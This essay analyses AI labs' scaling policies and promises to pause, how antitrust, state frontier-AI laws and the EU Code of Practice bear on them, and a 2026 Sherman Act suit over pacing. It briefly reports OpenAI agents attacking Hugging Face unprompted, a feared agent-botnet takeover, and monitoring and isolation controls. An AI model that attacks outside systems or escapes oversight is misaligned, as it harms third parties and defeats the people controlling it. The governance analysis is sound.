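OpenAI only partly halted Astra's development. Training and tests that met its new security requirements could continue, while a significant number of other tasks stayed paused. OpenAI required stronger isolation for code written by its models and extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with software tools. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The April 2025 framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so the partial pause may have complied with it, but an outsider would have trouble checking this.

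OpenAI also said that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* described the plan as a rewrite. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, still linked to the April 2025 announcement of the framework. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards at three stages: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

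### Why antitrust law treats a competitor exception more gently

A competitor exception weakens a safety policy, but it carries less antitrust risk than a joint pause, because a lab can use it without anyone's cooperation and its customers get a new model sooner.

Suppose proper safeguards would delay a model by four months. A lab that uses the exception spares its subscribers the wait. If two labs instead agree to pause, both labs' subscribers have to wait, and they may pay more because neither lab faces a better product from the other. They could sue for triple damages over that loss. The exception might put many more people in danger, but under *Professional Engineers*, an American court would not weigh that danger against the benefits of competition.

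A competitor exception still carries some legal risk. A plaintiff could portray it as a threat to drop safeguards if rivals drop theirs. Valassis had also announced how it would respond to its only rival's conduct. If several labs published matching clauses and all held back models, a plaintiff might argue that they had reached an understanding. But the plaintiff would need evidence of an agreement, and a clause that lets a lab release models sooner is weak evidence of a plan to delay them.

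Labs that agreed to relax their safeguards together would be in a far worse position, because they would be agreeing not to compete on safety, much as the diesel carmakers agreed not to compete on cleaner exhaust. A lab should also be careful about how it learns what its rivals are doing. Anthropic can compare itself with them using published tests and product releases, but private exchanges about future models could help a plaintiff prove an agreement.

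### Whether any policy contains a conditional pause

None of the versions in the table below contains a promise to pause if rivals do. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safety comes closest, because it takes effect only if all relevant competitors meet a standard. But they can meet that standard without slowing their training, and if they all stopped training, the commitment would not require Anthropic to stop. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so, but it did not add that statement to version 3.4 of its policy the following month.

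| Company and version | Threshold pause | Competitor exception | Conditional pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (September 2023) | Yes | Only in an extreme emergency | No |
| Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025) | Yes, after trying interim measures | Yes, if a rival without equivalent safeguards poses a serious risk | No |
| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | No general promise; delays depend on its lead or on rivals' safety | Yes, in effect: no promise to delay in a close race with a careless rival | No |
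| OpenAI 2 (April 2025) | Yes, at the Critical threshold | Yes, if total risk does not meaningfully rise and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's | No |
| Google DeepMind 2 (February 2025) | A hold is one possible response | Yes, in effect: adoption may depend on other developers | No |

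## 2025 to 2026: laws that hold developers to their published policies

A lab that promises a conditional pause in its scaling policy can change that policy without another party's consent, which it would usually need to change a contract. The strength of the promise therefore depends on the lab's own rules for changing the policy and on any law that penalises the lab for breaking the policy.

### Who can change the policy

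Under Anthropic's first policy, the board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust had no veto, although it has some influence because it elects directors. Under version 3.4, Anthropic says the Responsible Scaling Officer proposes updates and makes judgement calls about what the policy means. With a conditional pause, the power to interpret the policy could matter as much as the power to propose updates, because someone would have to decide whether a rival that had cut its training by 90 per cent had "stopped".

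The Trust has more power over Risk Reports that rely heavily on comparisons with rivals, because Anthropic needs its approval for them. If Anthropic wanted to end a pause because a rival had resumed training, it would probably use such a comparison, and the Trust could then refuse to approve the report.

Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least one executive who receives these reports does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets quarterly updates, and an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its procedures. These measures help enforce the current policy, but they do not stop the company from changing it.

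Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. When it lengthened its testing interval in 2024, it disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. Anthropic had a reasonable explanation for the longer interval, but a rival that had stopped training in reliance on Anthropic's promise would want to know how easily Anthropic could justify resuming.

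Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defends frequent revision of scaling policies. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, he objects to treating such a policy as a way of "binding oneself to the mast", and wants people to judge each change on its merits. Frequent revision makes sense for safety tests, which researchers are still learning to design. It makes less sense for a promise to pause if rivals do, because that promise is useful only if rivals expect the company to keep it even when it would rather not.

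### California

California was the first state to give these policies legal force. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards and outside testing, but the company chooses its own thresholds and need not promise to stop if a model reaches one.

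If a company breaks its own framework, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in that much about every 13 minutes. The act does not specify how to count violations, and no court has decided the question. The Attorney General might argue that each day of forbidden training is a separate violation, which would raise the maximum for a six-month breach to about $180 million.

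Whether the Attorney General could enforce a conditional pause would depend on its wording. Suppose Lab A promises in its framework to stop training within seven days after a named auditor confirms that Labs B and C have stopped. If the auditor confirms this and Lab A is still training after the seven days, the breach is fairly easy to prove. If Lab A promises only to stop when its rivals "verifiably" do, the Attorney General must first persuade a court that the rivals' evidence of having stopped was good enough.

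Whether the duty to comply covers a pause clause may also depend on which document contains it. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic presented a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for meeting the act and wrote that the RSP "will remain our voluntary safety policy". A pause clause that appeared only in the RSP might therefore fall outside the duty. The Attorney General could reply that the act defines a framework by its content, whatever the company calls it, and that the RSP also sets out how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk.

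Even if the RSP falls outside that duty, the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. A lab would probably violate this rule if it claimed to have paused while secretly training. But the act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so it probably would not penalize a lab that sincerely promised to pause and later changed its mind.

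The act does not prevent a company from weakening its framework. The company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of making a "material modification". The act does not define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) points out. Deleting a pause clause would almost certainly qualify, but a small change to the list of named rivals might not.

A developer has 30 days after changing its framework to publish the change, so rivals may learn of it too late. Lab A could amend its framework on 1 March, restart training the same day and publish the amendment on 31 March, while Labs B and C stayed idle for a month. The Attorney General could argue that Lab A had to follow the published version until it published the new one, but the act does not clearly require this. Anthropic wrote that the law stops developers from abandoning their commitments "quietly", but developers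 can still abandon them publicly.

The act's whistleblower protections may do more to expose a secret restart than the fine does to deter one. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents can report violations to the Attorney General and sue a company that retaliates. The act may not cover an engineer who works only on training runs, though California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who report legal violations.

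### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have copied much of California's act. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and contains the same duty to follow a published framework and the same 30-day rule for changes. The legislature first approved penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Amendments in 2026 cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

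New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, including rules on sending frameworks to it. The office might try to require notice before a company weakens a commitment, which would make rivals less likely to learn of the change too late. A company could object that the legislature has already set the deadline at 30 days after the change.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an outside audit. Large developers must comply with a published framework from 1 January 2028 and hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then has 30 days to publish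 a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

An Illinois auditor would have to check compliance with a conditional pause if the developer had included it in its framework. If several labs had made the same promise, each lab's published audits would give the others some evidence of whether it was keeping that promise. But a lab could resume training just after one audit and continue for most of a year before the next, and it could redact details of its training as trade secrets. Annual audits would therefore be more useful for settling disputes about a past pause than for maintaining a current one.

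California, too, considered requiring annual audits, starting in 2030. They were in a draft of its bill, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the final act left them out. Several bills in Congress would require audits or ways to shut down dangerous systems, but Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, reported in late 2026 that none had become law.

Under each of the three state acts, only the Attorney General can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own framework. New York and Illinois also expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations. California's act has no equally explicit bar, but Wilson Sonsini reads it as reserving penalties to the Attorney General. Labs B and C therefore could not use these acts to make Lab A keep its promise. They could only complain to the Attorney General, who might have little interest in helping three competitors stop work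 together.

### The EU's Code of Practice

European law goes further because it sets a standard that a company cannot remove by editing its own policy. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale harm to public health or safety. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that describes one way to do this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

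Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to write a framework, follow it and decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. If a model exceeds that level, they must reduce the risk before they go ahead, and if necessary keep the model off the market or withdraw it. This is a form of threshold pause. Each company sets its own criteria but has to justify them. It must send its framework and any update to the Commission's AI Office within five business days of approving it, and each update must record what changed and why.

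The Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since August 2026. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $40 billion could face a fine of up to $1.2 billion. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. However, the fines are for breaches of the AI Act rather than the Code, and a company that departs from the Code may be able to show that it met the Act's requirements in another way.

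If a lab broke its promise to pause when its rivals did, the Commission could ask why it had not followed its framework. The lab could answer that its model's risks were acceptable under the AI Act whatever its rivals were doing. If the Commission agreed, it would have little reason to fine the lab. The lab could also delete the promise and explain why, as long as it still controlled the risks from its models.

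### When a broken promise is deceptive

Consumer law applies to promises in any public document, including a voluntary policy. Section 5 of the FTC Act, which the FTC uses against invitations to collude, also bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions, even if the company did not intend to. The agency has often used this rule against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

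A 2004 case shows that the FTC can still act against a company that has amended its promise. Gateway Learning, which sold a reading programme called Hooked on Phonics, had promised not to rent out its customers' personal information. It rented the information anyway and then rewrote its policy to allow this. The FTC alleged that the company had deceived its customers, and that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information collected under the old one. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

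A lab that changes its pause clause is in a stronger position if it announces the change before resuming training. Its customers gave it nothing under the old promise that it then uses against them. At most, they paid for a subscription they can cancel. The FTC would have a better case if the lab had advertised a pause it never intended, or had resumed training while still telling customers it was paused. Even then, the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, many of whom choose a chatbot for its price or abilities.

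Customers can sue over false statements under many states' consumer laws. In California, they generally have to show that they relied on the statement and lost money as a result. California's Supreme Court held in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) that consumer law could cover a company's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, so a safety policy is not exempt merely because it deals with a public issue. Nike later settled for $1.5 million before any court ruled on whether its statements were false.

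Courts are less willing to enforce vague ideals. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim by investors in Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had violated the company's code of ethics, because such codes are "inherently aspirational". Similarly, under EU consumer law, a trader can mislead customers by breaking a code of conduct it claims to follow, but only if the commitment is firm and verifiable. A promise to stop within seven days of an auditor's notice might meet these tests, but a promise to "strongly consider pausing" probably would not.

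| Law | Who can act on a broken promise | Maximum penalty | Can the lab avoid the duty by amending first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Probably, if it publishes its reasons within 30 days |
| New York, from January 2027 | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | Probably, on the same terms |
| Illinois, from January 2028 | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | Probably, on the same terms |
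| EU AI Act, with fines since August 2026 | European Commission | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | It can drop the pause clause, but must still control systemic risks |
| Deception law | FTC, state officials and some customers | Varies | Usually, if the promise was sincere and it announces the change before resuming |

### What legal force changes for antitrust

A promise is more believable when breaking it is illegal, but the American fines add little credibility. If a secret restart is worth $500 million to a lab and carries a 50 per cent chance of a $1 million fine, the expected fine is only $500,000. The risk that an employee or auditor might expose the restart gives rivals more reason to trust the lab than the fine does.

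No court has ruled on how these laws interact with antitrust law, but their texts give labs little protection. A plaintiff could argue that labs with matching clauses chose to give one another assurances that a state would enforce. The labs could correctly reply that the law required them to publish their frameworks, but none of the laws required them to include a promise about their rivals. All three state acts also provide that their duties add to duties under other laws and do not relieve anyone of those other duties.

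A lab could not easily claim that state law had forced it to keep pausing, because it could obey both state law and antitrust law by leaving out the pause clause or deleting an existing one. The European Court of Justice used similar reasoning against the American wood pulp exporters. A state can sometimes shield companies from federal antitrust law, but only if it clearly intends to replace competition and actively supervises what the companies do. These acts do not require a joint pause, as a statute ordering every lab to stop would, and they do not require the state to supervise one.

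The laws could help a lab explain why its clause resembles a rival's. Each state act requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", so labs have a lawful reason to read and borrow from one another's frameworks. This explanation would be much weaker if the labs had met privately to decide what the consensus should be.

The required justifications could also become evidence. A lab that adds a pause clause to its framework must publish its reasons if the change is material. If it writes that it hopes to persuade rivals to stop too, a plaintiff can quote this as an invitation. If it later deletes the clause because "Lab B has resumed training", a plaintiff can argue that the lab was enforcing a bargain. A justification based on the lab's own risks would be safer, but it is difficult to write for a conditional pause because the clause depends on what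 rivals do.

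## June to December 2026: offers to slow down together, and the government's answer

AI labs made their 2026 offers to slow down in essays and social media posts, not in the frameworks that state law requires them to follow. Anthropic began with a cautious statement in June. By the end of September, six companies had signed an accord with the US president, but it does not require any of them to slow down.

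### Anthropic's statement in June

Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause under two conditions. Other developers at or near the frontier had to do the same, and there had to be systems that could confirm this and keep a bad actor from secretly using the slowdown to get ahead. Those systems did not exist, so the statement had no immediate effect. Favaro and Clark, who wrote the statement, said Anthropic would research such systems and help build them.

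The wording "we expect that we would slow down" left Anthropic free to change its mind even if both conditions were met. The company could also choose between slowing down and pausing, and did not say how long either would last.

Favaro and Clark thought a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, "agreeing to stop under the same conditions". They did not specify those conditions, but they wanted rules for starting and ending the pause and for settling disputes. The labs might, for example, stop when any of their models could do the work of a whole research team, and resume when a panel of outside experts accepted the safety evidence.

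The word "agreeing" in that passage matters for competition law because it describes a common commitment, not one lab's reaction to its rivals. But unlike Valassis in its price war, Anthropic proposed no terms to anyone, so the June statement is weak evidence of an invitation to collude and also a weak promise.

Some readers took it as a firmer offer than it was. On 29 June, a commentary in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, said Anthropic was "prepared to halt development" of its most lucrative products if its competitors verifiably did the same.

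Verification was the hardest condition to meet. Favaro and Clark distinguished detecting a hidden training run from the higher standard of verifying that a lab has stopped. They thought even detection would be much harder than for other technologies, partly because the equipment used for training has many other uses. The United States and the Soviet Union had verified compliance with a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but such arrangements took decades to build.

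Other observers questioned Anthropic's motives. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a week earlier, and that it had recently overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI lab, at $965 billion. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already accused it of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning an attempt to use regulation to slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects the accusation.

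### Amodei's three steps

In July, employees of the leading labs signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier*, which said that competitive pressure kept any company from slowing down alone. If they were right, a slowdown required either the labs to coordinate, which antitrust law might forbid, or a government to act on all of them at once.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the petition's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its own successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

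Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outsiders should confirm they had. He was not asking companies to stop training models. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, but he now believed that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, which labs and governments did not have to take strictly in order.

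| Step | What would happen | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's | A decision by each lab; Anthropic committed to this alone and wanted governments to require it of others |
| Democratic coordination | Frontier labs in democratic countries set common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress" | Coordination across the industry, with government support where this is "legally challenging" |
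| Global coordination | Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones | Agreement between states, and a way to verify compliance |

Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic offered them desks, access badges and company laptops. Letting evaluators in does not restrict a lab's output, so it carries little antitrust risk on its own. But Amodei also wanted the evaluators to verify any commitments on pace, which would provide part of the checking that the June statement said was missing.

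The second step creates the antitrust problem, and reports differ on what Amodei wanted from the government. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he asked the government to consider waivers that would let American companies coordinate and set safety standards. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes a waiver that would let rival labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The difference matters because a joint limit on pace is much closer to an output restriction than a minimum safety standard is, so it needs a waiver more.

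Amodei would have preferred regulation. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him calling it "the most effective method of pacing", because it would also bind companies unwilling to cooperate. But laws take time to pass. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that in the meantime AI companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards".

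Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He was presumably reassuring readers that caution need not be ruinous, but a plaintiff could use the sentence to suggest that the labs, like the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit*, had a motive to act together. The plaintiff would still need evidence that they did so.

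### What the other labs answered

Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote in a post reproduced in Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*, and he added that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. He called the commitment to independent evaluators "a great idea" and said "we will do the same". Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

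Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed Amodei's full plan, though Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes both as having joined his call. Altman promised only to admit evaluators, which does not delay a model, even if the promise looks like one company accepting another's proposal. He agreed that there was a need to slow down but offered no limit, date or condition.

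A plaintiff could still argue that leaders of rival companies had told one another in public, within hours, that they wanted to slow down. The chatbot users filed their lawsuit six days later. The labs could cite *Twombly* and answer that each man, without any assurance from the others, might have concluded from the Hugging Face attack that progress was too fast.

OpenAI took the view that labs could hold safety talks without a waiver. This is plausible for talks about how to test models or protect their weights, because such talks need not lead anyone to hold back a product. It is less convincing for talks about when to stop training. OpenAI's position also has a practical advantage, because if labs say they need permission for every safety talk, their lawyers may stop talks that are already legal.

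### Resistance in Washington and from smaller companies

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, was suspicious of the request for a waiver, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, refused to support it. Stanley Woodward of the Justice Department offered the labs a meeting.

In a meeting, labs could learn how the department viewed a particular plan, but private plaintiffs could still sue them if they went ahead. Lasting protection would require a statute, so opposition in Congress is a serious obstacle.

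PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies asked whether the waiver could strengthen the industry's largest companies. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI developer Cohere, was among those who objected.

Smaller companies have reason to worry about standards that their largest rivals write together. Anthropic agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative. That is $200 million a year, which would be 0.5 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion but half the revenue of one that takes in $400 million. A smaller lab would probably need fewer evaluators, but the cost would still be a greater burden.

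A limit on pace that applied only to the leading companies would give smaller ones time to catch up. The leaders would therefore want it to cover any rival that came close, and a company that had just reached the frontier might have to stop before it could earn back its investment.

Critics on the left and right suspected that the largest companies would benefit. The right-wing magazine The American Conservative called the likely result an AI cartel and warned that heavy regulation would crush new companies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), in the liberal magazine Washington Monthly, called the request for an exemption a ruse but also suggested how to organise safety talks in the meantime.

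The American Conservative also questioned how independent the evaluators would be. METR, a research group that Dario Amodei gave as an example, says it takes no money from AI companies. But it gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, which Holden Karnofsky co-founded. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. These connections matter for a conditional pause because a rival would have to trust the evaluators' word that Anthropic had stopped, though they do not show that METR is biased.

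President Trump rejected the slowdown itself. Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in The New Republic, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI either.

China's reaction was also hostile. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, portrayed Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep American companies dominant. This was a poor start for his third step, and it made the June condition, that labs in several countries agree to stop, look harder to meet.

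### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names the executives as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which supplies chips for training AI models.

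They began from the principle that each company is responsible for developing "its own technology safely", in the words of the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have four layers of controls:

- **Monitoring** of its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
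- **An internal team** that checks whether the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An independent auditor or evaluator** from outside the company that assesses the same controls.
- **An independent committee of the board** that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

If a model in training starts to probe a stranger's computers, as OpenAI's agents did, the monitoring should catch it, the internal team should make sure the company repairs the fault, and the auditor and the board committee should learn whether the controls worked. The company may need to stop training while it does this, but the four layers include no rule for when it must stop or for how long, and no limit on how capable its next model may be.

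The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies do not have to use a common auditor or testing method, so their results may be hard to compare. A company that falsely claimed to follow the accord could still face a case under deception laws.

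Zuckerberg welcomed the accord as "a significant positive step" because the leaders of the major American labs had committed to controls and audits. He did not present it as a way to slow development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the White House's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

The signatures make it easy for an antitrust plaintiff to prove that the companies made an agreement. But they agreed to supervise their own models, and each can develop new ones as fast as it likes, so the plaintiff would have difficulty showing that the four layers restrain trade.

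The companies also promised to meet to "establish standards and best practices", and those meetings carry more risk. The companies could defend an agreement on a test for models that hack without permission as a minimum standard, but the accord would not help them if they agreed that nobody would start a large training run before March. It does not exempt anyone from antitrust law, and Trump's signature could not create an exemption without a statute. The signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn the controls into law.

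### Amodei turns to legislation

The second step in Amodei's September essay was mainly for companies to coordinate, with government support where necessary. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described that step as a proposal that "democratic governments and industry work together to govern the pace of AI". He then outlined a law based on five principles, none of which is an antitrust exemption. If a law sets each lab's obligations, the labs have much less need to agree with one another.

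The first three principles cover risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The law would apply only to frontier companies, which partly addresses the objection about smaller rivals.

The other two principles deal directly with pace. After training a much more capable model, a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified government agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also stop a lab from training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds unless its safety measures had improved to match. Amodei preferred this to a cap on computing power, but he left the specific thresholds to the agency.

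Anthropic adopted a shorter version of the waiting period on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. This rule applies whatever its rivals do, so it carries little antitrust risk. The 14 days are less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose. He presented Anthropic's voluntary measures, including the delay to its next model, as experiments, not permanent commitments.

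Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He reasoned that if only six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely powerful AI, waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days. Even a legal wait of 90 days per generation would add only about a year and a half, and only if none of the waiting overlapped with work the lab had to do anyway.

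Amodei also defended what he calls the Race to the Top, a way to influence rivals without an agreement. Anthropic adopts a safety practice, and some job candidates choose to work there because of it. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect on customers and the media. Competition law allows this because the companies are competing to be safer.

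The method works less well for a pause. Amodei admits that it works best for the leading company, and a leader that stops training may soon lose its place. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by staying in front Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He adds that a company can still set an example from second place, which Amodei accepts.

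The November essay also makes Anthropic's June statement harder to interpret. In June, Favaro and Clark thought it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause. In November, Amodei called pausing undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The two positions are compatible if the pause also covered Chinese labs and others could verify that they had stopped. By late November the United States and China had moved towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline does not limit what either country builds. He added that Anthropic "would stop" if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a condition that depends on Anthropic's own view rather than on what its rivals do.

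Some members of Congress wanted to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, answered Amodei by promoting a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. A ban would bind every lab under American law without the labs having to agree with each other, but it would not bind labs in China.

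## The lawsuit over the slowdown and the lawyers' dispute about it

Six days after Amodei published his September essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots asked a federal court in San Francisco to treat it as the opening offer in an illegal agreement. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* (docket 3:26-cv-10693, according to one press report), they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of agreeing to slow the improvement of their competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they sued under Section 1 of the Sherman Act and want a jury trial, triple damages and an injunction. By December 2026, no court had found that the companies agreed to anything, and there was no public report of a ruling on whether the case could go ahead.

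The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They subscribe to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent everyone else in the country who pays for those services, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) explains. They say a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

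Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow for safety, but call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the labs asking Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

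An injunction that followed those limits would leave each lab free to delay its own models, strengthen its own safeguards and let in outside evaluators. It would stop the labs from deciding together how fast to go but wouldn't make any of them go faster, so the plaintiffs could win and still wait just as long for new models.

### An agreement made in public

The plaintiffs rely on press reports and public statements by named executives. They have no leaked emails, meeting minutes or confidential witnesses. They argue that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan and Tom's Hardware describe how the plaintiffs use the main statements.

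| Date in 2026 | Statement | How the plaintiffs use it |
|---|---|---|
| July | Petition about the competitive pressure against slowing down alone | The start of the coordination |
| 12 September | Amodei's essay | The offer, and, because it asks for a waiver, proof that the companies knew they were coordinating |
| 12 September | Replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis | The acceptance |
| 14 September | Altman writes that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption | Proof that the companies meant to go ahead anyway |
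| 15 September | Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirms several weeks of work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind | The same |

Altman agreed with Amodei in the everyday sense, as two bakers might agree that bread is too cheap. The bakers break the law only if they commit to doing something about it together. Altman promised only to admit evaluators, which does not delay any model, and Musk's whole reply was three words long. To win, the plaintiffs must show that such remarks amounted to a common commitment and explain what each company had committed to do.

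The request for a waiver can also support the companies, because someone who says he needs permission to coordinate with his rivals probably hasn't done so yet. Altman's answer is harder to interpret. He welcomed a federal framework for safety requirements and then wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The plaintiffs have a much better case if "the work" meant limits on pace that the labs would set together than if it meant stronger safeguards at OpenAI, which the company could adopt on its own.

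Awareness of legal risk proves less than the plaintiffs suggest. A company can break Section 1 without knowing it, and careful companies ask lawyers about plans that turn out to be lawful.

Lehane's remark may be the plaintiffs' best evidence, because it shows that rivals were in direct contact. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* cites a Bloomberg report that the three companies had been working together on AI safety, and that Lehane saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. The plaintiffs can argue that only discovery will show whether the talks also covered pace. The companies can answer that engineers may discuss how to keep an AI agent inside its test environment without promising to build fewer agents. Under *Twombly*, the plaintiffs need facts that suggest the companies agreed on pace, and an opportunity to agree is not enough.

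The evidence is also uneven. Lehane did not mention SpaceXAI, so the case against that company depends heavily on Musk's three words. The July petition came from employees, who don't normally commit their employer to anything by signing a petition. If the important talks began weeks before 12 September, the essay and the replies were not the offer and acceptance. The plaintiffs could argue that the executives were announcing an earlier deal, but they would then need evidence of it.

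*Interstate Circuit* helps the subscribers' case somewhat, because the Court inferred an agreement even though the film distributors never publicly answered the cinema chain's letter. But those distributors had all imposed the same unusual terms on other cinemas. The subscribers sued within a week, before the labs had done much that anyone could compare.

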